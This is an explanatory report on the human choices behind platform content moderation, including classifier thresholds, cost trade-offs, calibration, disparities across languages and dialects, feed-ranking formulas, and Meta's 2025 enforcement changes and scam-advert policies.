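# Human decisions behind platform AI: who sets moderation thresholds, engagement metrics and moderator training, and why they are hard to audit

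## Where do people make decisions in an automated moderation system?

Large social media platforms run two kinds of automated system on users' posts. One enforces the rules by removing posts, making them harder to find, restricting accounts or sending doubtful cases to a person. The other orders the feed, the stream of posts that a user sees on opening the app. People make few of the individual decisions in either system, but they make the general ones, such as what the rules forbid and what raises a post's position in the feed.

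Platforms enforce their rules largely with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post, account or advert is to break a particular rule. People choose a threshold, the score above which the platform takes a given action. Platforms also employ moderators to review posts against the rules, and use the moderators' judgements to train the classifiers.

Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which has automated much of its moderation. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review. They say human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the system decides them. They give no figures, and "eligible" leaves room for exceptions. According to Meta's *Transforming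 content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account.

Following a single post is the easiest way to find the human decisions. Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of a message insulting an ethnic group, with the caption "look what my neighbour sent me". The platform has a rule against hate speech.

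### From the written rule to the classifier

Somebody first had to decide whether that rule covers a person who repeats an insult to complain about it. The published rules may not make this clear. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws on two years of discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. It explains that some companies give their moderators longer internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and worked examples, and may never publish them. A single line in those guidelines can determine what happens to the screenshot.

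According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a language model for content labelling, large platforms mostly do not allow frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy writers therefore write detailed guidelines that try to cover every awkward case and include instructions on when to pass a post up to a specialist.

Moderators, many of whom work for contractors, then apply the guidelines to real posts, labelling each one as breaking a rule or not. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio platform Spotify, describes the standard next steps. Engineers train a model on the labelled posts, adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the labels, and then run it on new posts. Labellers sometimes disagree, and their disagreements become part of the training data. When a company revises a guideline, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so the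 model may keep applying the old rule.

According to Meta (2022), its artificial intelligence teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or process text. Its integrity teams, which are responsible for enforcing the rules at scale, build narrower models on top of these, such as one that predicts whether a post is hate speech. Separate software then uses the prediction to select whether to delete the post, demote it (show it lower in feeds or to fewer people) or queue it for human review.

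### Matching copies of known material

Before a classifier scores the screenshot, the platform typically checks whether the image is a copy of something it has already banned. Hash-matching software converts an image or video into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known material. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the main systems: YouTube's Content ID for copyright material in 2007, PhotoDNA for child sexual abuse material in 2009, and a shared database of terrorist content that several companies announced in 2016, which became the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

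Hash matching reuses a judgement that a person, or sometimes a classifier, made about the original post when it was added to the database. People choose which items go into the database and how closely a copy must match. Meta illustrates the second choice with three pictures. The first contains a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top, and should match. The third looks almost the same as the first, but two small changes of wording make the headline true. Loose matching would remove the true headline too, while strict matching would miss the screenshot.

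A classifier scores posts that match nothing in the database, including material no moderator has seen. It can also make kinds of errors that exact-copy matching avoids.

### Score, action and appeal

The screenshot matches nothing, so a hate speech classifier scores it, say at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. People choose the thresholds that determine what happens next. In an example from training material by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the platform automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. Under those settings, the screenshot goes to a moderator. If the removal threshold were 0.85, the platform would remove it without human review, and if the review threshold were 0.9, the platform would do nothing. Lowering a threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also causes more mistakes.

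How often platforms act on a classifier's score without human review varies between platforms and between rules on the same platform. Ofcom quotes a 2022 statement by YouTube that, for most categories, its classifiers only flagged content for a moderator. Meta reports in *How technology detects violations* that most of its removals happen automatically. In the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99 per cent of the posts Pinterest took down as spam and 3 per cent of those it took down for self-harm, according to Pinterest figures in Ofcom's report.

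While the screenshot waits for review, it usually stays visible, though the platform may demote it. The wait depends on the number of moderators and the order of the queue. Meta ranks waiting items by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break the rules. These criteria can conflict. In a hypothetical example from Ofcom, one post is almost certainly vicious abuse and gets 100 views an hour, while another may be mildly harmful and gets 10,000 views an hour and climbing. Somebody has to decide in advance which of them a moderator sees first.

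The moderator reads the caption, consults the guidelines and leaves the screenshot up or takes it down. Meta uses every reviewer decision as a new label to train its technology, so a moderator who misreads the caption also affects later posts. Users can report the screenshot too, but Meta's software handles some reports without a person looking at them.

If the screenshot is removed, the person who posted it can normally appeal. The platform then reviews the post again and either upholds the removal or restores the post. A company may also restore posts without an appeal, for example after discovering that a faulty system removed too many. People decide who or what conducts the second review and whether it applies the same standard as the first.

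### How platforms measure the results

Platforms often publish four measures, and a small example shows how they differ. In a set of 1,000 posts, 25 break the hate speech rule. The system removes 20 posts, of which 15 broke the rule and five did not. Those five are wrongful removals, and the ten rule-breaking posts still up are missed violations.

Precision is the share of removals that were right, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, here 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone, here 985 out of 1,000, or 98.5 per cent. A system that removed nothing would be 97.5 per cent accurate on the same posts, because 975 of them were within the rules. Kayyali warns that a company can tell a lawmaker that its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any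 of these three measures.

Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that went to rule-breaking material. If the 1,000 posts drew 100,000 views between them, and the 25 rule-breaking ones drew 200, prevalence is 0.2 per cent. If one of the ten missed posts then goes viral and collects another 5,000 views, prevalence rises to about 5 per cent. Precision, recall and accuracy do not change, because they count posts rather than views.

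No platform can count like this in practice, because nobody has checked every post, so platforms estimate from samples. Agarwal and colleagues explain that platforms typically estimate precision by having experts audit a random sample of enforcement decisions. The experts work from the same rulebook as the system they are checking. For prevalence, Meta's *Prevalence* describes sampling views and having people label the content shown in each. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. The sampling covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views, and leaves out private messages.

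When violations are rare, the choice of labeller can greatly affect measured prevalence. Pinterest estimates prevalence daily with a large language model as the labeller, and its staff check the model against labels by subject experts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 100 of every 100,000 views show rule-breaking content and the labeller wrongly marks one in every thousand of the remaining views. This adds about 100 false detections, which roughly doubles the measured prevalence. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false detections, and its staff decide how closely the model must match human labels before a new metric goes into use. Meta has announced that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports (*Integrity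 Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

### The same post in the feed

While the screenshot is up, it also competes for a place in other people's feeds. On Facebook, the system first gathers recent posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, excluding those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, and further steps reduce the reach of problematic ones. More than 100 models then make predictions, such as how likely the user is to comment on a post, share it, hide it, or say in a survey that it was worth their time. The system combines these predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, before adding adverts and recommended posts from strangers.

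The combining step is ordinary arithmetic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by Meta engineers, give the core of the Instagram formula as a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Each prediction is an estimate for one user action, and each weight sets how much that action counts. (The live version also multiplies some groups of terms.) A higher weight on comments raises the score of every post likely to attract them, without any change to the models.

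Other platforms use similar formulas. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn predicts likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", which means that a member stays on a post beyond a set time, and combines the scores with weights. Someone at LinkedIn has to decide how many seconds count as long, and the number varies with the type of post. X released the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and X's accompanying description also defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, meaning measurable user actions.

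Instagram uses an automated search to help choose weights. The search tries out settings on live users and looks for those that do best on a few "north-star" metrics. People then mostly decide which metrics the search should optimize and which predictions to feed into it. Chen and colleagues report that adding a term to the formula is a configuration change, which engineers can ship within hours and reverse just as fast.

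Both pipelines use the classifier's output. Meta lists the likelihood that a post breaks its rules as a ranking signal, so a score of 0.86 for hate speech can push the screenshot down the feed, while a high predicted number of comments pushes it up. Which signal prevails depends on how people have configured the system. At one or more of the services Ofcom interviewed, several expert teams work together on that calibration.

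### The choices and who makes them

Companies divide the work in broadly similar ways, though titles and team boundaries differ. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists engineering, which builds models, and data science, which measures violations, as parts of trust and safety work. Meta calls much the same field "integrity".

| Step | What people choose | Who usually chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and guidelines | What is forbidden, and with which exceptions | Policy team; executives on contentious rules |
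| Labels | Who labels, what training they get, how to settle disagreements | Operations team; outside contractors do much of the labelling |
| Hash matching | What enters the database, how close a copy must be | Integrity or trust and safety team, sometimes with industry bodies |
| Classifier | Which examples to train on, which tests to pass before launch | AI and integrity engineers |
| Threshold | The score that leads to removal, demotion or review | Integrity or trust and safety team, with policy staff |
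| Review queue | What moderators see first, how many moderators to employ | Operations team; executives through the budget |
| Appeal | Who reviews again, and by what standard | Policy and operations teams |
| Quality figures | What to sample, who labels it, how much error to accept | Data science team |
| Feed formula | Which user actions to predict, how to weight them | Product and growth teams, ranking engineers |
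| Feed goals | Which metrics the formula should raise | Product and growth teams, executives |

Executives can intervene in any of these steps. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence to remove content. Some choices are made without a formal decision. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, a teaching text, lists unwritten norms and everyday engineering decisions among the influences on moderation.

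Large language models are also changing how teams divide the work. A platform can now put its policy into a prompt, the written instructions to the model, and have the model judge posts directly, without a labelled training set. Policy writers then need to know how wording and layout affect the model's output, and the engineers who adjust the prompt help interpret the rules. Palla and colleagues caution that these engineers often have no training in policy.

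## What does a threshold decide?

The classifier scored the neighbour's screenshot at 0.86, and the platform's thresholds determined what happened to it. Setting a threshold means choosing how many wrongful removals to accept for each extra violation caught. Engineers can estimate those numbers, but they cannot calculate how bad each kind of mistake is. Yadav (2026) calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant" in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a test of cheap automated moderation.

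### The cost rule

Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. If the platform removes it, there is a 1 − p chance that the removal is wrongful, a mistake that costs c_FP. If the platform leaves it up, there is a chance p of a missed violation, which costs c_FN. (FP and FN stand for false positive and false negative.) If correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs are:

removing the post: (1 − p) × c_FP

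leaving it up: p × c_FN

Removal is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. In the simpler version used here, only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error matters, so nobody has to express them in money. Every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not the people who set it had one in mind.

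| Threshold | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | A miss is 5 times as bad as a wrongful removal |
| 0.50 | The two mistakes are equally bad |
| 0.80 | A wrongful removal is 4 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.95 | A wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.99 | A wrongful removal is 99 times as bad as a miss |

Meta has used the 95 per cent level for banning advertisers it suspects of fraud, and TSPA's training example used 0.99 for automatic removal.

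With a threshold of 0.17, a platform removes many posts that are probably within the rules, which can be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost the bank the whole amount. By the same logic, missing a violation that a million people will see is worse than missing one that ten will see, and a single threshold for all posts does not account for that difference.

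Classification software often uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide in the documentation for the popular software library scikit-learn, warns that this is probably not the best setting for the task at hand. A team that keeps the default treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

### When a score is not a probability

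The cost rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often posts are violations. About 80 per cent of all posts that score 0.8 should be violations, so nobody can check calibration from a single post. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. When the forecast chance of rain was between 40 and 49 per cent, it rained on eight of 15 occasions, or 53 per cent, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

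Moderation models often err in the other direction. Yadav tested a commercial model on public comments that several people had each rated for toxicity. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 chance of being toxic, on average only 49 per cent of the raters agreed. A platform that set its removal threshold at 0.97 and trusted the model's scores would believe it was treating a wrongful removal as about 32 times as bad as a miss. If the raters' 49 per cent were the true probability, it would be treating the two as about equally bad. The comparison is imperfect, because an even split among raters may reflect different values rather than a 50 per cent chance of error.

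Engineers can correct overconfidence after training. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none), divides by a fixed number and converts back. The best number for each model ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 2.7 turns a score of 0.95 into about 0.75, and dividing by 9.0 turns it into about 0.58. The correction made the average gap between confidence and accuracy 2.8 to 6 times smaller. It kept the items in the same order, so it did not make any model better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

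No correction works best everywhere. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined guard models, which check requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Temperature scaling helped more with replies. For requests, measuring each model's bias on a blank input and adjusting for it usually worked better. Corrections can also be incomplete. Yadav reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the raters' judgements from 0.33 to 0.13 on ordinary comments.

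A platform with uncalibrated scores can instead use labelled examples to find the threshold with the lowest total cost. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it must repeat this search whenever the costs or the share of violations changes.

### A million posts

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 break a rule. The platform can set a low threshold, set a high one or remove nothing.

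| | Low threshold | High threshold | Remove nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 4,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Missed violations | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,990 | 199 | 0 |
| Precision | 67% | 93% | n/a |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 99.70% | 99.73% | 99.50% |

Accuracy barely distinguishes the options, and it is highest at the high threshold, which misses half the violations.

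Moving from the high threshold to the low one removes 1,500 more violations and 1,791 more posts that broke no rule. The low threshold is therefore better only if 1,500 × c_FN is greater than 1,791 × c_FP, meaning that a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The cost rule gives the same answer. Of the 3,291 posts that score between the two thresholds, 46 per cent are violations, and a threshold of 0.46 implies a ratio of 1.2.

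Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still choose different thresholds, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful removal, the low threshold does less total harm (3,990, against 5,199 for the high one). If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a miss, the high threshold does less (2,898, against 4,980 for the low one). Removing nothing is the best of the three options only if a wrongful removal is more than about 12.6 times as bad as a miss.

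Some companies set a target for precision instead of stating how bad each kind of error is. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) suggests using the precision of human moderators as the minimum and then catching as many violations as possible. The method is for platforms that buy scores from an outside service. The service scores an image separately for features such as weapons, blood and rude gestures, and the platform combines the results with a rule, such as "a child, and either a weapon or violence". A score of 0.42 may be high enough for one feature and too low for another, so each feature needs its own threshold. The software adjusts all the thresholds together to raise recall, with a penalty for falling below the target precision, and finds a good combination within seconds.

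A precision target can hide how doubtful some removals are, because precision is an average over everything removed. In the example, 67 per cent of all removals at the low threshold were correct, but only 46 per cent of the removals added by lowering the threshold were correct.

### Removal, demotion and review

Removal, demotion and review each need their own threshold. Demotion usually does less damage than removal if the classifier is wrong, but also prevents less harm if it is right. Suppose that a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, and that demotion prevents half the harm of a post that breaks the rules but does a fifth of the damage of a wrongful removal if the post is acceptable. The same arithmetic then favours demoting posts whose probability of breaking the rules is between about 0.29 and 0.62, and removing those above that range.

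Yadav adds a fixed cost for each post that a moderator reviews. In one of Yadav's settings, a miss costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. Leaving a post up then costs less than a review if p, the probability that the post breaks the rules, is below 0.1. Removing it costs less than a review if p is above 0.5, so moderators should review the posts in between. If a review cost 0.2, they should review posts with p between 0.04 and 0.8. If it cost 1, an automatic decision would always cost less. These figures assume that moderators make no mistakes. If they do make mistakes, fewer posts are worth sending to them.

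The cost of a review may include only wages. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which trains a second model to estimate when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, calculates this cost by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly pay. Under that formula, lower pay for moderators justifies more human review.

In the million-post example, the platform could keep the high threshold for automatic removal and send the 3,291 posts between the two thresholds to moderators. If the moderators made no mistakes, the system would catch 4,000 violations and wrongly remove only 199 posts. However, a service with a billion posts a day would need almost 3.3 million reviews a day for this one rule. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in December 2021 Meta had about 15,000 reviewers, who examined over 2 million items a day across all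 its rules.

With a limited number of moderators, the score a post needs to reach one depends on how busy they are. In the system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe, Meta valued the review of a violating post roughly as follows:

value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

People chose the severity of each type of violation, and tuned the constant so that severe posts with few viewers still got enough priority. These numbers serve much the same purpose as c_FN in the cost rule. To make scores from many classifiers comparable, the system rescaled them every five minutes using moderators' latest decisions. In a test in August 2021, the new system raised the total value by 13 per cent with the same number of moderators, with a margin of error from about 1 to 25 per cent.

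With low review capacity, a platform misses most violations of some rules. *HateDay* (2024) tested the best publicly available hate speech models on a representative sample of one day's tweets. Moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 1 per cent of tweets would catch only 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80 per cent, they would have to review at least 10 per cent of all tweets. A platform can choose to pay for more capacity. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that reported staffing was too low to catch most hate speech, but estimated that AI-guided review could prevent most engagement with it at a cost below the maximum regulatory fines.

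People must also decide which kind of doubt should send a post to human review. Yadav found that the commercial model's confidence barely predicted whether human raters would disagree, and that it was often very high for sarcastic or coded comments that divided them. Measuring the model's uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, identified contested comments much better. But using the model's original confidence reduced the total penalty for mistakes more in 12 of 15 penalty settings. The advantage of the narrower questions also disappeared on a hate speech dataset from another platform.

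### How far models differ

The threshold's effect depends on the model it is used with. Hu gave each model the same items, about half of them harmful, and asked it to flag the harmful ones. The first five models in the table are small and open-weight, and gpt-5.4-mini is from OpenAI.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
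| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy (83 and 80 per cent), but Gemma's mistakes were mostly false alarms and Qwen's were mostly misses. A platform that replaced one with the other could change what it removes without anyone deciding to. Small changes to a prompt can have the same effect. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the models' tendency to flag too much or too little reversed in 4 of 12 tests.

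An improvement to a model can make moderation worse if the threshold stays the same. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that return probabilities instead of text, on posts from Bluesky. In one test, Laya was given five similar posts with their past decisions. It became better at ranking harmful posts above harmless ones, but its accuracy fell from 62.2 to 50.5 per cent. In a separate test, Jev's stated confidence was at least 0.8 for about 72 per cent of posts, and about 94 per cent of those decisions were correct. Laya's was at least 0.8 for about 19 per cent of posts, and about 63 per cent of those decisions were correct.

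### Languages and groups

One threshold can also produce different mistakes for different users. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on hate speech examples in eleven languages. One toxicity classifier typically scored harmless examples at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42 per cent of the harmless examples in French and 58 per cent in Portuguese. It missed 54 per cent of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or insults) in French and 25 per cent in Portuguese. These error rates are likely to be much higher than on ordinary posts, because many of the harmless examples were designed to resemble hate speech.

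Separate thresholds for each language could even out such differences, but only if the classifier can tell hateful posts from harmless ones. This classifier was close to guessing in every language. Two larger models did much better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so no threshold would have made them reliable there.

Counting only wrongful flags can make a model look fair in a language it moderates poorly. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of the larger models, flagged 20 per cent of the harmless examples in Latin-script Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77 per cent of the implicit hate, compared with 9 per cent in English. Small tests, however, exaggerate differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10 per cent error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples in each would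 still show an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst results.

Dialects raise a similar problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model was more likely to falsely flag harmless posts in African American English than in standard American English, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold for African American English would reduce wrongful removals, but would also give its speakers less protection from abuse written in that dialect.

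Some measured gaps between groups come partly from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about other groups. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in wrongful flags largely disappeared, while the differences in missed hate remained. The mistakes about reclaimed slurs are still harmful, because people do use these words. Another model, MiniMax, made mistakes that did not depend on the group. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, as the user did with the neighbour's message.

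### When violations become rarer or more common

The share of posts that break a rule, called the base rate, can change while the classifier and threshold stay the same. Suppose violations in the million-post example fall from 5,000 to 500. At the low threshold, the system still catches 80 per cent of them, or 400, and removes 0.2 per cent of the harmless posts, or 1,999. Precision falls from 67 to 17 per cent, while accuracy rises slightly to 99.79 per cent. If violations instead rise to 50,000, precision rises to about 95 per cent.

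Elkan shows how to update a calibrated probability when the base rate changes. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 means the odds that a post breaks the rule are 9 to 1. If violations fall from 5,000 to 500 per million posts, the odds for a post with that score also fall about tenfold, to about 0.9 to 1, or a 47 per cent chance.

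This correction matters for training too, because developers often train classifiers on a higher share of violations than the platform contains. If half the training examples are violations but only one post in 200 on the platform is, a post must score above 0.995 before it is more likely than not to violate the rule.

Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can mislead in the same way. If gpt-5.4-mini had the same error rates on the million posts as Hu measured on the benchmark, it would catch about 4,030 violations and wrongly flag about 96,500 posts, a precision of 4 per cent. Its real precision would probably be higher, because some of the benchmark's harmless items are meant to provoke false alarms.

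Elkan's formula assumes that only the number of violations changes, not what violations and harmless posts look like. On social media both can change at once. After the men's European football championship final in 2021, users sent Black players racist comments using emojis that were harmless elsewhere. Retraining the existing classifiers would have taken too long, according to Avadhanula and colleagues, so Meta built a special model to flag posts that combined those emojis with talk of football.

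## Who sets the thresholds, and on what grounds?

Platforms rarely publish their moderation thresholds and explain them even less often. Most of the documented cases come from Meta. Its chief executive announced one change, journalists obtained internal documents about others, and lawyers suing the company made it disclose a few settings under oath. Each of these sources is selective, because either Meta or its critics chose what to include.

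### Meta's change of January 2025

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), a recorded statement from 7 January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. In terms of the cost rule, he was giving more weight to wrongful removals and less to missed violations. He did not state the old or new thresholds.

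Some of his reasons concerned scale. He argued that a system that wrongly removes just 1 per cent of posts affects millions of people. Others were political. He described the recent US elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech, accused governments and established media of pushing for censorship, and promised to work with President Trump against foreign governments that targeted American companies. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as writing that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". Meta had already admitted in December 2024 that its error rates were "too high", as The National News Desk reported in *Meta says it's moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming in Trump administration* (2024). Trump had won the election by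 then, so the timing does not show whether errors or politics mattered more.

At the same time, Meta decided to act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. If nobody reports a post, this has the same effect as a threshold that no score can reach. Meta also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, so some posts stopped being violations.

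Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) later estimated how often the old system had been wrong. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off automated systems that made too many errors, given other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the reduction had reached more than 75 per cent on a weekly basis.

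A count of mistakes can fall just because a platform removes less. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly. If engineers cancelled half the removals at random, wrongful removals would fall to 75, but precision would stay at 85 per cent and the system would catch 425 violations instead of 850. If they raised the threshold instead, the system might remove 800 posts, 75 of them wrongly. Precision would rise to about 91 per cent, and the system would still catch 725 violations. In either case, the platform could truthfully report that it had halved its mistakes.

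Meta did remove less in most of the categories that EMARKETER compared:

| Action on Facebook and Instagram | January–March 2024 | January–March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |
| Fake accounts | 631 million | 1 billion | +58% |

The reported fall in mistakes covers only the United States, but these totals do not, so the two cannot be combined to calculate the new precision. The total for hateful conduct fell the most, and this is also the category most affected by the looser rules on immigration and gender.

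Changing a rule changes what counts as an error. Once Meta allows a certain insult, leaving it up is no longer a missed violation, so the measured prevalence of violations can fall even though users see the same posts. If an old classifier keeps removing the insult, each removal now counts as a mistake. To isolate the effect of the threshold, Meta would have had to keep the rules fixed and raise the threshold for a random share of posts, but its reports describe no such test.

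Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, partly because of the work on reducing mistakes. Meta called this increase small, though it was a relative rise of roughly 30 to 50 per cent. In the second quarter, Meta reported another increase in violent content on Facebook and attributed it to the same work, without mentioning other causes. It then took steps to limit the increase, including better guidance on enforcement. Measured nudity on Instagram also rose that quarter, which Meta attributed solely to improved measurement.

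Meta made an exception for teenagers, for whom it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful content without waiting for a report. In effect, it gave missed violations more weight when the viewer was young. Meta also began using large language models to identify posts that very likely break no rule. It may take these posts out of the review queue, so someone has to decide how high the model's confidence must be.

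### Scam adverts and the 95 per cent rule

Platforms earn money from the adverts they leave up, including fraudulent ones. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of stories based on internal Meta documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95 per cent certain that the advertiser is committing fraud. Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. But the victims, not Meta, bear most of the cost of a missed fraudster.

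Suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more for adverts. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and in 2024 Meta began to handicap those it suspected, a practice it called "penalty bids". Suppose a suspect bids $6 against an honest advertiser's $5, and Meta counts only three-quarters of the suspect's bid. The bid is then worth $4.50 and loses, and the suspect would have to bid more than $6.67 to win. The penalty reduces the number of scam adverts, but Meta earns more from each one that still gets through. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

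According to a document from February 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters put this at about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking honest adverts by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

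If such a limit is enforced, it can override the cost rule. A team that lowers its threshold from 95 to 90 per cent bans more fraudsters and loses more revenue. Once it reaches the limit, it has to stop, however much harm the remaining fraudsters do. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from scam adverts it considered "higher risk", and the $135 million limit was about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion earned in six months. The limit may have been less tight than this comparison suggests, because another advertiser can buy a banned scammer's space, so Meta loses less than the scammer was paying.

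Senior executives set the overall pace. In October 2024 they presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where Meta feared regulators would soon act. After the meeting, the executives in charge of integrity set targets for the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. They aimed to cut it from an estimated 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027.

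Staff also compared this revenue with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to a document from November 2024, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied this was company policy. He said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach", and called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Meta did not give Reuters a corrected estimate.

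Regulators in Taiwan legally required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. It decided against verifying all advertisers worldwide, which its staff expected to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 per cent of total revenue. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

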